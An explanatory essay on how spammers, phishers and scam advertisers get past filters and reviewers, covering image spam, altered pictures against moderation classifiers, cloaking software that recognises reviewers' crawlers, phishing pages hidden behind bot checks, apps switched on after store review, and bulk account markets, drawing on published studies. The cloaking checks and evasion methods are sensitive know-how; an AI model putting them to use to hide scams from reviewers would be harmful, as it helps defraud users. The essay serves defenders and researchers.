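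Better filters are one explanation for the decline of image spam. In eWeek's *Has Pump-and-Dump Spam Been Dumped?*, Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos said that anti-spam companies had worked hard against image spam, and that some scammers had moved to PDFs as a result. The brief popularity of PDFs supports this view. A PDF makes an offer no more attractive and takes extra effort to open, so its main advantage was probably that many filters could not yet read it. But Biggio and colleagues' results suggest that OCR was not the main improvement. Their emails dated from July 2006 to February 2007, the height of the boom, and SpamAssassin could catch four-fifths of them without reading the pictures.

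Pictures also made the messages larger. Help Net Security's *Spam statistics* (2008) cites Symantec's finding that 84% of image spam was between 10 and 50 kilobytes, while by the following winter 64% of all spam was between 2 and 5 kilobytes. A spammer with a fixed amount of bandwidth could send ten 3-kilobyte messages in place of one 30-kilobyte picture. This helps explain why spammers would drop pictures once pictures no longer got many more messages through, but it can't explain the timing, since pictures were just as large when image spam was growing.

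A third explanation is that the main product stopped selling. Threatpost, citing IBM researchers, reports that the overwhelming majority of image spam in 2007 promoted penny stocks, which are cheap shares in small companies. In a "pump and dump" scheme, the promoter buys shares, sends spam to push up the price, then sells to the people who believed it. Images suit this scheme unusually well because the promoter, unlike the watch seller, needs no link, only readers who remember the company's name or trading symbol.

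On 8 March 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, suspended trading in 35 such companies for at least ten days. A suspension can leave the promoter holding shares that nobody can buy. Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, compared campaigns before and after that date, using a public archive of 41,135 stock emails:

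| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stock emails per day in the archive | 51.1 | 7.6 |
| Share price on the day of heaviest spam, compared with the market | 1.3% higher | No clear difference |
| Trading volume on that day | 260% higher | No significant increase |

Promoters had no reason to pay for spam if it no longer raised the price. But Hu and colleagues warn that a change in how the archive collected emails could have affected their results, although its owner told them nothing had changed.

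The decline may also have begun before the suspensions. The SEC's (2007) monthly count of spam complaints fell from 221,036 in December 2006 to 163,522 in January 2007. It barely changed in February, then fell every month from March to June, when it reached 69,967. The suspensions probably sped up the decline. In Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown*, Doug Bowers of Symantec called them one of several things likely to be pushing the numbers down. Marshal's *Spam Volume Increases 50 Per Cent* (2008) suggests another cause, that spammers had overused stock tips and people had stopped responding.

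Security companies also disagreed about how far stock spam fell. Marshal, an email security company, put it at 50% of all spam in February 2007 and 1% in the second half of the year. Symantec reported only a 30% fall in the first half of 2007 compared with the previous six months. Cluley doubted Marshal's figures and speculated that Marshal had a smaller sample or was missing stock spam in new formats.

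Image spam seems to have fallen so rapidly because stock spam, which accounted for most of the images, stopped being profitable. Spammers probably switched to PDFs because of filters. Both changes could have happened without filters becoming good at reading distorted text.

### Image spam returns

Image spam came back several times, usually to sell medicines. In IBM's weekly figures it reached 13.5% of spam in October 2008 and 13% in late April 2009. Other companies counted far more. Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report* gives an average of 28.2% for 2009 and a peak of 56.4% on 5 April. Because the counts differ so much between companies, each company's figures are useful mainly for comparison with its own earlier ones.

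Another wave began in December 2013. This time the spammers made few random changes and used the same picture for six days on average. Once a filter had the first copy, a simple checksum would have caught the rest. Below the picture they put faint padding text, often from Wikipedia. IBM's researchers weren't sure why spammers had returned to such old methods, but suggested that they expected filters to be unprepared after nearly five years.

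Phishing emails now often put their text in images, as Dalmiere and colleagues found in their French sample. Biggio and colleagues had expected OCR to work better on phishing than on other image spam, because an email that claims to come from a bank has to look professional. Covering the bank's logo and message with coloured speckles would make the recipient suspicious.

*VBSF* (2025) applies OCR to the whole email, including ordinary text. It renders the message as an image of what the recipient would see, extracts the words from that image, and passes them to a text classifier. This handles text in pictures as well as several older HTML tricks. Text in the background colour does not show up in the rendered image, and a word split by invisible code appears whole.

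QR codes let phishers put the link in a picture too. A QR code is a square pattern that stores data, often a web address, and a phone's camera can read it. A filter that checks only the links in an email's text and HTML misses the link in the code. Scanning the code also moves the victim from a work computer, where the employer may block known phishing sites, to a phone that may have no such protection.

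Filters can also decode QR codes, and software reads an ordinary code more easily than distorted text because the code is designed for machines. But a sender only needs the code to work in the scanner that the intended victims use. Researchers found 1,430 QR codes in pornographic advertisements on Chinese social media. ZBar, a widely used open-source scanner, failed to read 595 of them (41.6%), while the scanner in the messaging app WeChat could still read them. Many had round corner markers instead of the standard squares, or too little contrast. The researchers handled the contrast problem by separating light from dark at seven levels of brightness instead of the one a standard scanner uses.

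### Altered pictures on Chinese platforms

The QR codes come from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of altered images that real advertisers used. The study collected about 3.8 million images from busy Baidu Tieba forums between March and July 2018, and another 229,000 from comments on popular Sina Weibo accounts in July and August. Both platforms ban pornography, but the advertisers used it to attract attention to pornographic apps and videos, gambling sites, drugs and other products.

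To find the advertisements, the researchers built a program called Malèna. It first kept pictures that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs to give a contact. Next it located the people in each picture and examined them separately from the background, where much of the added noise would be. Finally, it ran the suspicious pictures through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one had missed. That left 4,353 images, which the advertisers had altered in seven ways:

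| Alteration | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changing the colours | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture, such as brick | 3.0% |
| Making the picture semi-transparent, usually over another one | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers often combined alterations, and 816 images had at least three.

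Yahoo's detector did best, but it caught only 39.7% of the images. Baidu's caught 35.5%, although most of the images came from Baidu's own forums. All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images. These figures understate how well the detectors worked, because the researchers left out every picture that all four caught. For the same reason, they don't measure how often an altered picture gets through.

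Yuan and colleagues tested the alterations more fairly in a separate experiment. They applied five of them, at four settings each, to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and submitted the results to Google's and Yahoo's detectors. All five could lower the detectors' scores. Light noise had most of the effect of heavy noise, while stronger blurring worked better. Red-tinted pictures were the easiest to detect and green-tinted ones the hardest, which suggests that the detectors relied partly on skin colour. Turning a picture on its side had little effect, but tilting it diagonally had a larger one, perhaps because the training data had few tilted pictures.

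A person notices at once that a picture is green, tilted or partly covered by a sticker. The sticker can turn a white pixel black, a change of 255 grey levels, while the attacker in the earlier ℓ∞ example could change each pixel by only 4. Viewers put up with the damage because they can still tell what the picture shows and how to contact the seller. The advertiser has to preserve those two things but doesn't need to hide the alterations.

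The researchers also looked for imperceptible changes like those academic attacks produce. They searched for clear, apparently undamaged pictures that had got past all four detectors and found none. To check that Malèna could find such pictures, they made 200 of them with a standard white-box attack on Yahoo's model. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, and Malèna caught 196. So Malèna would probably have found pictures like these if advertisers had used them, though the test covered only one method of attack.

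The advertisers seem to have used a fixed set of edits. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of the same picture. Advertisers also sometimes reposted an image unchanged, and one appeared 4,171 times on Tieba.

Chinese platforms may be unusual. In a smaller search of Twitter, the researchers found only 6 such images among 80,000, about one-fourteenth of the rate in the Chinese collection. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. The detectors in the study are also old, but *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) found that simple image changes still reverse the decisions of three commercial moderation services.

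### Copies of the Christchurch video

People can also defeat image matching without intending to. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook, whose classifiers did not flag the broadcast. Rosen (2019) explains in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that Facebook had too few examples of such events to train the classifiers, and that a more sensitive system might send reviewers too many live-streamed video games. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live, and the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

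By then at least one viewer had made a copy. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 or so, about a fifth, appeared on the site before Facebook removed them. Those totals include only the copies Facebook found. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that Facebook later raised its count to 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack.

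Facebook was looking for videos that resembled the original, so changing a pixel or two would not have been enough to get past it. One way to detect a resemblance is with a perceptual hash, which summarises a picture so that similar pictures get similar summaries. The version Yuan and colleagues used in Malèna reduces a picture to 128 ones and zeros. The hashes of identical pictures match in every position, and those of unrelated pictures match in about half. Deciding how many differences to allow involves the same trade-off as setting a spam threshold.

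Rosen counts more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video. A core group kept editing and uploading it to defeat the matching system. Many other people accidentally made it harder to recognise by filming a television or recording their computer screen. Websites cut it into new formats to attract visitors. Some people who shared it admired the killer, but others were curious or wanted to condemn the attack.

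Facebook had far less trouble with official propaganda from ISIS, which the terrorist group's followers shared but the wider public and the news media did not rebroadcast. For the Christchurch video, Facebook added an experimental system that matched sound. Filming a screen changes the picture's angle, brightness and edges, but the soundtrack can remain recognisable.

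## How do phishers and scam advertisers show reviewers one thing and victims another?

The watch seller's email needs a link to the shop, and a filter can follow that link before any buyer does. The shop's server can recognise the filter's software and send it a blog about repairing old clocks, but show everyone else the replica watches. Showing harmless content to reviewers and scanners and the real content to intended victims is called cloaking. The classifier is right to label the clock blog harmless, and training it on more examples would not help because it never receives the shop page.

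*Detecting Cloaking in Web Pages* (2006) reports a talk by Baoning Wu of Lehigh University on websites that cheated search engines by sending one page to the search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, and another to people. To catch this reliably, a detector has to fetch a page at least twice, once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser. A difference between the copies may still be innocent, since many honest websites send different pages to phones, foreign visitors or returning customers.

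### How does a server recognise a reviewer?

Scammers can buy cloaking software, which shows reviewers one page and victims another. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) examined the ten cloaking packages that members of underground forums discussed most. Prices ranged from $167 to $13,188. The table shows what the six most sophisticated packages checked.

| Check | Why it helps to pick out reviewers | Packages, out of 6 |
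|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Search engines and security companies often use known addresses | 6 |
| Browser's stated identity | Some crawlers announce themselves by name | 6 |
| Previous page | Customers arrive from search results, while crawlers may go straight to the page | 6 |
| Name registered to the address | An unlisted address may still have "google" in its name | 4 |
| Country | Visitors from outside the target country are unlikely to be customers | 4 |
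| Whether the browser runs JavaScript | Simple crawlers don't run it | 3 |
| Search words | Customers have searched for the product | 2 |
| Repeat visits | Reviewers may come back within a day | 2 |
| Order of actions | Customers click on a link within minutes, while crawlers may save it for later | 2 |

Four of the ten cloaking packages came with a blocklist of reviewers' IP addresses. Three of the lists were copied from the same subscription service, which charged $350 a year, updated its list twice a day and covered 54,166 addresses, mostly belonging to search engines. The fourth covered more than 51 million addresses at 122 organisations, including 30 security companies and the whole of MIT's network. A scammer who uses it loses any potential victims at MIT, but that loss is small compared with the benefit of keeping researchers out.

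Academics had already described subtler ways to identify a browser, such as checking its list of fonts, but the packages did not use them. Invernizzi and colleagues think the developers had no reason to add complicated checks while simple ones worked.

Some sellers offer cloaking as a service. In April 2020 Facebook sued Basant Gajjar, who it said sold cloaking under the name LeadCloak. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Sues Software Developer For Allegedly Circumventing Ad Review Filters*, the complaint linked the service to "hundreds" of ads, some of them about COVID-19 or cryptocurrency. Romero (2020), in *Addressing Deceptive Advertising Practices*, gives the example of an ad whose link takes Facebook's review system to a page selling a sweater and users to something quite different.

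### How common was cloaking on Google?

Invernizzi and colleagues also built a detector. It visited each web address as 11 kinds of visitor, from a basic robot that identified itself as Google's crawler to a browser that imitated an Android phone on a mobile network. Each kind visited three times, so the detector could measure how much the page changed on its own. The detector then compared the text, layout, images and redirects that each kind received.

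The researchers tested the cloaking detector on 75,079 addresses from popular websites and 19,867 from shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular sites and missed 18% of the shops. Some of the missed shops had gone offline or weren't cloaking, so its real miss rate was probably lower.

They then ran the detector on search results for luxury brands and on ads for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. It flagged 11.7% of the 115,071 search results and 4.9% of the 20,506 ads as cloaked. If its error rates were the same as in the test, the true shares would be about 13% for the search results and about 5% for the ads. The researchers picked search terms that scammers favour, so cloaking must have been much rarer on Google as a whole. They suggest that scammers cloaked fewer ads than search results because ads cost money.

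About half of the cloaked ads depended on whether the visitor's browser ran JavaScript. About a fifth checked whether the visitor appeared to be Google, and 18% waited for a click. Most kept the visitor on the same page and changed its content. For example, one popular subtitles site showed Android users a fake system notification that led to a dubious app.

### Phishing messages that passed every filter

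In those packages, the server usually decides what to send when a request arrives. A phisher can also send every visitor a script that runs checks in the browser before showing the phishing page, which researchers call client-side cloaking. Zhang and colleagues sorted these scripts into three groups in their 2021 study CrawlPhish. Some wait for a click or a mouse movement. Others check for signs of an automated browser, such as disabled cookies. The rest exploit how crawlers behave, for example by waiting a few seconds before loading the phishing page, because some crawlers leave before then.

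The most detailed recent evidence comes from *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues. They worked with five companies that together receive more than 60 million emails a month. Commercial security products block 17% of these. Employees report about 14,000 of the delivered messages each month, and an expert examines every report. Between January and October 2024, the experts judged 5,181 reported messages malicious, roughly one for every 100,000 delivered.

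About half of the 5,181 had no link or other web content. Most of these were the first step in a fraud, such as a false demand for an overdue payment. Another 1,551 led to a working fake login page, and in 1,137 of those cases the page imitated that of one of the five companies.

The researchers analysed the defences on 1,267 of the messages that led to fake logins. In 943 of them (74.4%), the phishers had put the page behind Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that keeps automated programs out of websites. It checks the visitor's browser and network address, and usually requires the visitor to tick a box. In 314 cases the page also used Google's reCAPTCHA, typically in the background after Turnstile, so that victims had only one visible test to pass. Phishers in 2024 could therefore use sophisticated visitor checks for free. Because so many honest websites use the same services, a filter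 can't treat them as proof of phishing, just as it can't with Base64.

Some phishers added their own obstacles. In 47 cases the victim had to enter a one-time password sent in a separate message, and in 11 the victim had to solve a custom challenge, such as a simple sum. A script found in 151 messages took the recipient's email address from the link and checked it against the attacker's list of targets before loading the page, so the page would not load for a researcher who lacked a recipient's personal link. Some pages also shifted their colours slightly, perhaps to confuse software that compares screenshots.

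One trick worked without checking the visitor. In 35 messages, the QR code contained stray characters before the web address. Phone cameras ignored them and offered to open the link. In tests with such codes, two of three leading email security products found no link and passed the message as harmless. Both companies fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

Phishers also prepared their domains in advance. Filters treat new domains as suspicious, and some security companies count a domain as new for 90 days. The median phishing domain was about 24 days old when its message arrived, so it would fail a 90-day test but could pass a shorter one. About a fifth of the domains were more than 90 days old. At least 20 belonged to small businesses whose websites the phishers had hacked.

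A phisher doesn't need to stay hidden for long. Oest and colleagues, cited by Boulila and colleagues, found that a typical attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that anti-phishing organisations identified it nine hours after the first visit. A phisher can also get past a filter that checks links only on delivery by sending a link to a harmless page at night, then putting up the fake login a few hours later, before the recipient starts work.

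The study can't show how often cloaking succeeds, because it covers only messages that an employee noticed and reported, and people may find it easiest to spot a fake version of a login page they use every day. The researchers also couldn't see how the security products worked, so they could not tell which trick, if any, had got a particular message through. Another 823 messages led to error pages. Many of those sites were probably dead, but some may have used cloaking to block the researchers' crawler.

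### Ads that hide the offer, and ads that don't

An advertising platform has to review both the ad and the page it links to, but a scammer can keep that page clean and put the fraud on a later one. *ScamWorld* (2026), a study of how AI shopping agents cope with fraud, describes the top Google ad for "rolling tv on wheels", which led to a page that redirected visitors after about a second to a fake shop on another domain. The shop used the name of the supermarket chain Aldi. A crawler that left before the redirect would have missed it, though nobody outside Google knows what Google's reviewers received.

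In October 2026 David Vallejo, an analytics engineer, clicked on a Google ad for Google's own cloud service. Rijo (2026) explains in *Analytics engineer phished through Google ad for Google Cloud Console* that the ad led to a copy of the service's homepage on Google's free website hosting. Only the login button led to the attacker's domain. Vallejo's account doesn't establish that the page treated reviewers differently, and the first page may instead have looked too much like Google to arouse suspicion.

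An advertiser can also make the ad itself look innocent. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) reports that some advertisers of "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, use harmless pictures to avoid nudity detection, and that others quickly replace blocked domains. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong over ads for CrushAI, a group of these apps. The same source accuses the company of repeatedly trying to get round ad review after Meta had removed its ads, but does not say which methods it used. These are still allegations, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Sues Hong Kong Firm in Crackdown on Deepfake Nude Apps* (2025) makes clear.

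Some nudify ads contain no nudity, so a nudity classifier correctly passes them. In response, Meta built a detector for these ads, expanded its list of suspicious words and emojis, and began matching new ads against ones it had already removed.

Many deceptive ads get through without hiding anything. Researchers at New York University and Radboud University built a tool called AdLens to search Google's public archive of ads. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported* describes how it works. A cheap program first picks out ads that resemble known scams, and several language models then judge them. From about 188,000 ads for software and related products, AdLens identified:

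| Type of ad | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scareware | 238 | A warning that 33 types of virus have damaged the user's phone |
| False claims | 3,346 | A promise to locate anyone from a phone number |
| Hidden advertiser or purpose | 258 | An ad with only a "Continue" button |

People in Europe had seen these ads more than 100 million times in total, and one ad had run for over two years. Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* on the Russian news site SecurityLab, points out that several of the models AdLens used were Google's own. The language models took less than 12 hours on a graphics processor that cost $1.57 an hour, so the price of checking does not explain why the ads were still running.

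Google reports a much better record. According to the Associated Press (2026), the company says its AI tools caught more than 99% of rule-breaking ads in 2025 before anyone saw them, and that it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads. The two accounts are compatible, because even 1% of 8.3 billion is 83 million ads. Google's percentage also presumably covers only the violations it recognised, and when the researchers reported more than 20 of the ads, Google decided that most of them broke no rules. Either Google's standard is too lax or AdLens's is too strict, but these figures don't show which.

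AdLens examined the ads and did not test whether the pages behind them were cloaked. Its results still suggest that reviewers also miss things attackers don't hide, such as an open promise to track a stranger's phone.

### Apps that change after review

Apple reviews every app before it appears in the App Store. On 1 December 2026 the security researcher Hussein Saleh reported 19 apps that had passed this review in 12 days by posing as harmless tools, including one for quotations and another for a shop's accounts. In *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, Saleh (2026) explains that each contained a second, hidden app, which the attacker turned on from a remote server after approval. The attacker did not have to submit an update, so Apple had nothing new to review.

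The app then presented itself as Meta Ads Manager, which businesses use to run their Facebook advertising. It opened Facebook's real login page inside its own browser and copied the session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Two-factor authentication did not protect victims, because they completed a genuine login and the attacker took the resulting cookies. When Saleh logged in to an earlier app of this kind with a test account in 2025, the account's advertising business disappeared within two to four hours. Two of the new apps also appeared in the top ad position for the search "ads manager", above Meta's real app.

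Saleh had reported the scheme to Apple in July 2025. Apple removed the apps he identified then, but eventually closed his report because its product security team doesn't handle malicious apps. *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report that Apple removed all 19 new apps the day after Saleh published his findings. AppleInsider's *Apple pulls fake Meta Ads Manager apps, but ignores the larger pattern* (2026) also reports the removal. Both accounts draw on Saleh's investigation, though Apple's quick response suggests it accepted his main point. Nobody has published download figures, so the number of victims is unknown.

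A month earlier, Apple had removed 19 other apps, which hid tools for making sexual deepfakes behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026).

Apple forbids hidden or dormant features in apps, and it made that rule more prominent in October 2026. The rule is hard to enforce by inspection because developers of honest apps also use remote switches, for example to introduce a feature gradually. A reviewer who finds a switch can't tell what the developer will do with it later.

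### What do the defences cost an attacker?

The most direct defence is a crawler that looks like an ordinary visitor. Boulila and colleagues ran their crawler in a normal Chrome browser on a physical laptop, connected it through a mobile phone network, and simulated mouse movements. They tested it and seven other crawlers against three systems that detect automated visitors. Only three crawlers, including theirs, got past all three systems. The crawler from Canada's national cyber security centre failed every test.

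Better-disguised crawlers force attackers to use better checks, but attackers may get those for free. Cloudflare paid the researchers a reward for showing how their crawler beat Turnstile. If Cloudflare fixes the weakness, it will protect phishing pages along with everyone else's. The bigger drawback for attackers is probably lost victims, because every extra password, puzzle or restriction stops some people from reaching the fake page. Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloakers to lose more real visitors as they became more selective.

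Repeat visits from different places make it harder to hide the harmful page, because the attacker has to recognise every one of the reviewer's disguises. But 33 visits to each address are a heavy load for a company that checks billions of them. Invernizzi and colleagues found that a smaller system with three kinds of visitor still raised few false alarms, though it missed about twice as many cloaked pages. Visiting again later also helps against pages and apps that change after approval. Microsoft does this for email links by checking them when the recipient clicks, which works only if the checking software can pass for the recipient.

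Defenders can detect cloaking without disguising their crawler by comparing the page it received with the page that reaches the visitor's own computer. Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) proposed such a system in *Cloaker Catcher* because crawlers alone can't detect cloaking by a server that recognises their addresses. Invernizzi and colleagues suggest a version in which a search engine attaches to each link a short summary of the page its crawler received. The browser warns the user if the page that arrives is very different. An attacker can't hide the scam page from this visitor without losing the victim. Making the two pages more alike would avoid the warning but leave less room for malicious content. The system can raise false alarms on pages that change often, such as news sites, and users lose privacy if their browsers report what they visit.

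Some phishers save effort by loading a fake login page's logo or background picture directly from the real company's website, but this can expose them. It happened in 339 of the 1,137 messages that led to imitations of a company's login page. The company could spot these requests in its own records and find the fake page early. The phisher can easily avoid this by copying the pictures.

Removing one ad at a time does little to hinder an advertiser. After the AdLens researchers reported an ad that led to a domain linked to a malware campaign, Google removed that ad but left 41 others for the same domain running. Blocking the domain would have stopped all 42, but Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that these advertisers often change domains. Sharing the addresses between companies makes each domain less useful to the advertiser. Between late March and June 2025, Meta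 gave other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses connected with nudify apps.

Platforms can also make advertisers prove who they are. Courington (2026), in *6 tips to stay safe online and spot modern advertising scams*, recommends that Google's users check an advertiser's verified identity. Verification doesn't expose a cloaked page, but it makes it harder to return after a ban, because the advertiser needs another identity or a stolen account. How much this deters attackers depends on how easily they can get one. Newsday reports that Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, more than 4 million of them for scams. Apple threatens to close the accounts of developers who hide features, but Heer (2026), in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, doubts that this deters them much, since each of the fake Meta apps came from a different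 developer account.

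## How do blocked senders return under new accounts, and what does a new account cost?

Suppose the watch seller moves from email to a social network. A classifier identifies the offer as spam, and the network closes the account. The next day the seller posts the same offer from another account. This is account rotation: replacing blocked accounts, addresses or domains with new ones. The seller doesn't need to misspell a word or distort a picture, because he expects the classifier to catch the message. Cutwail's operators did much the same with infected computers, most of which were on a blocklist within six hours.

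Thomas, Grier and colleagues (2011), in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, studied more than 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months. Twitter caught 77% of the spam accounts within a day of their first tweet, but five campaigns with a combined 145,000 accounts ran for months. Fewer than 9% of the accounts formed relationships with ordinary users. About half instead mentioned strangers by name to reach people who didn't follow them, and spammers who work this way have no audience to lose when they are banned.

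### How merchants make accounts in bulk

Websites make it harder to register thousands of accounts by limiting sign-ups from one IP address, requiring a CAPTCHA, and asking users to confirm an email address or phone number. Merchants who specialise in getting past these checks sell the finished accounts to spammers.

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. Ten merchants had their own websites, five advertised on forums, and twelve used freelance job sites such as Fiverr. The median price was 4 cents an account, and merchants filled 70% of the orders within a day. Eight merchants supplied duplicates, and one tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times.

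According to Twitter's registration records, merchants registered 79% of these accounts from unique internet addresses in 164 countries, probably by using hacked computers. The researchers estimated the size of each merchant's supply of addresses with a method that biologists use to count fish. They split a batch of accounts registered within 24 hours into an earlier and a later half, then checked how many addresses appeared in both. Suppose each half used 500 addresses, and 25 of the later ones, or 5%, had also appeared in the earlier half. The earlier 500 were then probably about 5% of the merchant's supply, so the whole supply would be roughly 10,000. The highest estimate for any merchant was about 22,000 addresses on a single day.

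Email confirmation was a small obstacle. Merchants had confirmed 77% of the accounts, mostly with Hotmail addresses, which sold for about half a cent each. A Twitter account cost 4.7 cents on average with a confirmed address and 3 cents without one. That 1.7-cent difference is more than the price of an address, so the rest was presumably a charge for the work of answering the confirmation message, or reflected differences between merchants.

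More than half of the accounts came without the password to their email address, and merchants sometimes resold those addresses as "second-hand" at a 20% discount. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues pointed out that if Twitter asked a suspicious account to confirm its email again, many buyers would be unable to do so.

### The people who solve CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, traditionally a picture of distorted letters. The roles are the reverse of those in image spam, because the website distorts the text and the spammer has to read it. This gives the defender an unusual advantage, since a website can change its distortion quickly, while the attacker has to write new software to recognise it.

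*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) compares the cost of solving CAPTCHAs with software and with human labour. If a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of the CAPTCHAs it attempts, while workers charge 50 cents per thousand solved, the program has to solve 20 million, in more than 65 million attempts, before it becomes cheaper. By then the website will probably have changed the puzzle. The owner of one solving service had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

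Most services therefore sent the CAPTCHAs to people. The spammer's software uploads a CAPTCHA, a worker types the answer, and the software enters it on the website. The researchers submitted a CAPTCHA every five minutes to eight such services, for up to four months. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. All but one had a median accuracy of 86% to 90%, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

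To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent them pictures that read "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. Most retyped the instruction, but 1,583 gave a time, and 78% of those times matched the time zone that includes China. Pay had fallen as the work moved to poorer countries. Advertisements offered up to $10 per thousand in 2007, while 75 cents was common by 2010. One service published the earnings of its top 100 workers, who averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009. A month later, after the service cut its bonuses, they averaged $47.

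Human solvers could also switch to a new kind of puzzle. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA on one of its sites, asking visitors to tell cats from dogs. Five weeks later a solving service offered answers to it for $4 per thousand, double its normal price.

A CAPTCHA at these prices adds a fraction of a cent to the cost of an account, but it can still slow merchants down. Twitter showed one only after repeated registrations from the same IP address, and 92% of the merchants' attempts then failed. The merchants either kept trying or avoided the CAPTCHA by switching to a new address.

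### Phone numbers

Phone verification makes accounts more expensive for attackers, because each account needs a number that can receive a text message. In 2013, merchants advertised Facebook accounts for 10 cents without a verified phone and for 45 cents to $1.50 with one. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a set of slides by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, puts phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times the price of other accounts.

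Attackers then found cheaper numbers that Google would accept, which made phone verification less of an obstacle. For the study behind those slides, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined a random sample of 300,000 more that Google supplied. Merchants relied heavily on free internet phone services, which gave them numbers without SIM cards, and also used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Prices for verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%, until Google began to penalise verifications from the phone companies that attackers abused most.

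*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced a daily index of what vendors charge to receive a verification text for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025).

| Verification | Average price |
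|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 |
| Amazon, all countries | $0.12 |
| X or Instagram, all countries | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to more expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. A vendor can use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, which keeps the price of each verification low.

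These are advertised prices for one of the things an account needs, and the verification text doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. The main difference was between virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise, and physical SIM cards, which look like ordinary customers' cards.

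WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, which reveals its country, so an influence campaign needs local numbers to look convincing. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, with no such pattern for Facebook or Instagram. Demand from political campaigns would explain this, but the index tracks prices and stock, not buyers.

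Laws can restrict supply in one country without closing the market. After Russia banned registrations on behalf of third parties, vendors suspended Russian verifications as of September 2025, but vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that receive verification texts. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) reports that websites selling ready-made accounts have continued to multiply since late 2024, though DomainTools sells security products.

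### What a ban adds to the cost of a message

If an account costs c and sends n messages before the platform bans it, rotation adds c/n to the cost of each message. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* covers 80 million tweets from suspended accounts, or about 73 per account. At 4 cents an account, that comes to about 55 cents per thousand tweets. The price and the tweet count come from different years, and the dataset includes only part of Twitter's traffic, so the true cost was probably lower. For comparison, Spamdot's members charged 10 to 50 cents to send a thousand emails.

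The next table applies the formula to other prices and survival times.

| Price of an account | Cost per 1,000 messages if the ban comes after 1,000 | After 100 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $0.04 | $0.40 | $4 |
| 10 cents | $0.10 | $1 | $10 |
| $1 | $1 | $10 | $100 |

Banning accounts after a tenth as many messages raises the cost per message as much as making accounts ten times more expensive. Whether either makes spam unprofitable depends on what a message earns. If an account costs c and the average message earns r, the account pays for itself after c/r messages. Motoyama and colleagues use an estimate of $0.00001 per message from a study of pharmaceutical spam, though they warn that this is a single study of email and that a tweet may earn more or less. At that rate, a spammer who pays only for a CAPTCHA, at a tenth of a cent, breaks even after 100 messages. A 4-cent account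 would need 4,000 messages, and a $1 account 100,000.

Raising the price of an account burdens every new user, including honest people who have no phone or don't want to give their number. Banning accounts faster affects only those the platform suspects, but the platform has less evidence when it acts and will make more mistakes. Honest users will also accept only so much trouble at registration, which limits how far the price can rise, whereas a platform that recognises a fraudulent account before its first message reduces n to zero, and the buyer gets nothing for the money.

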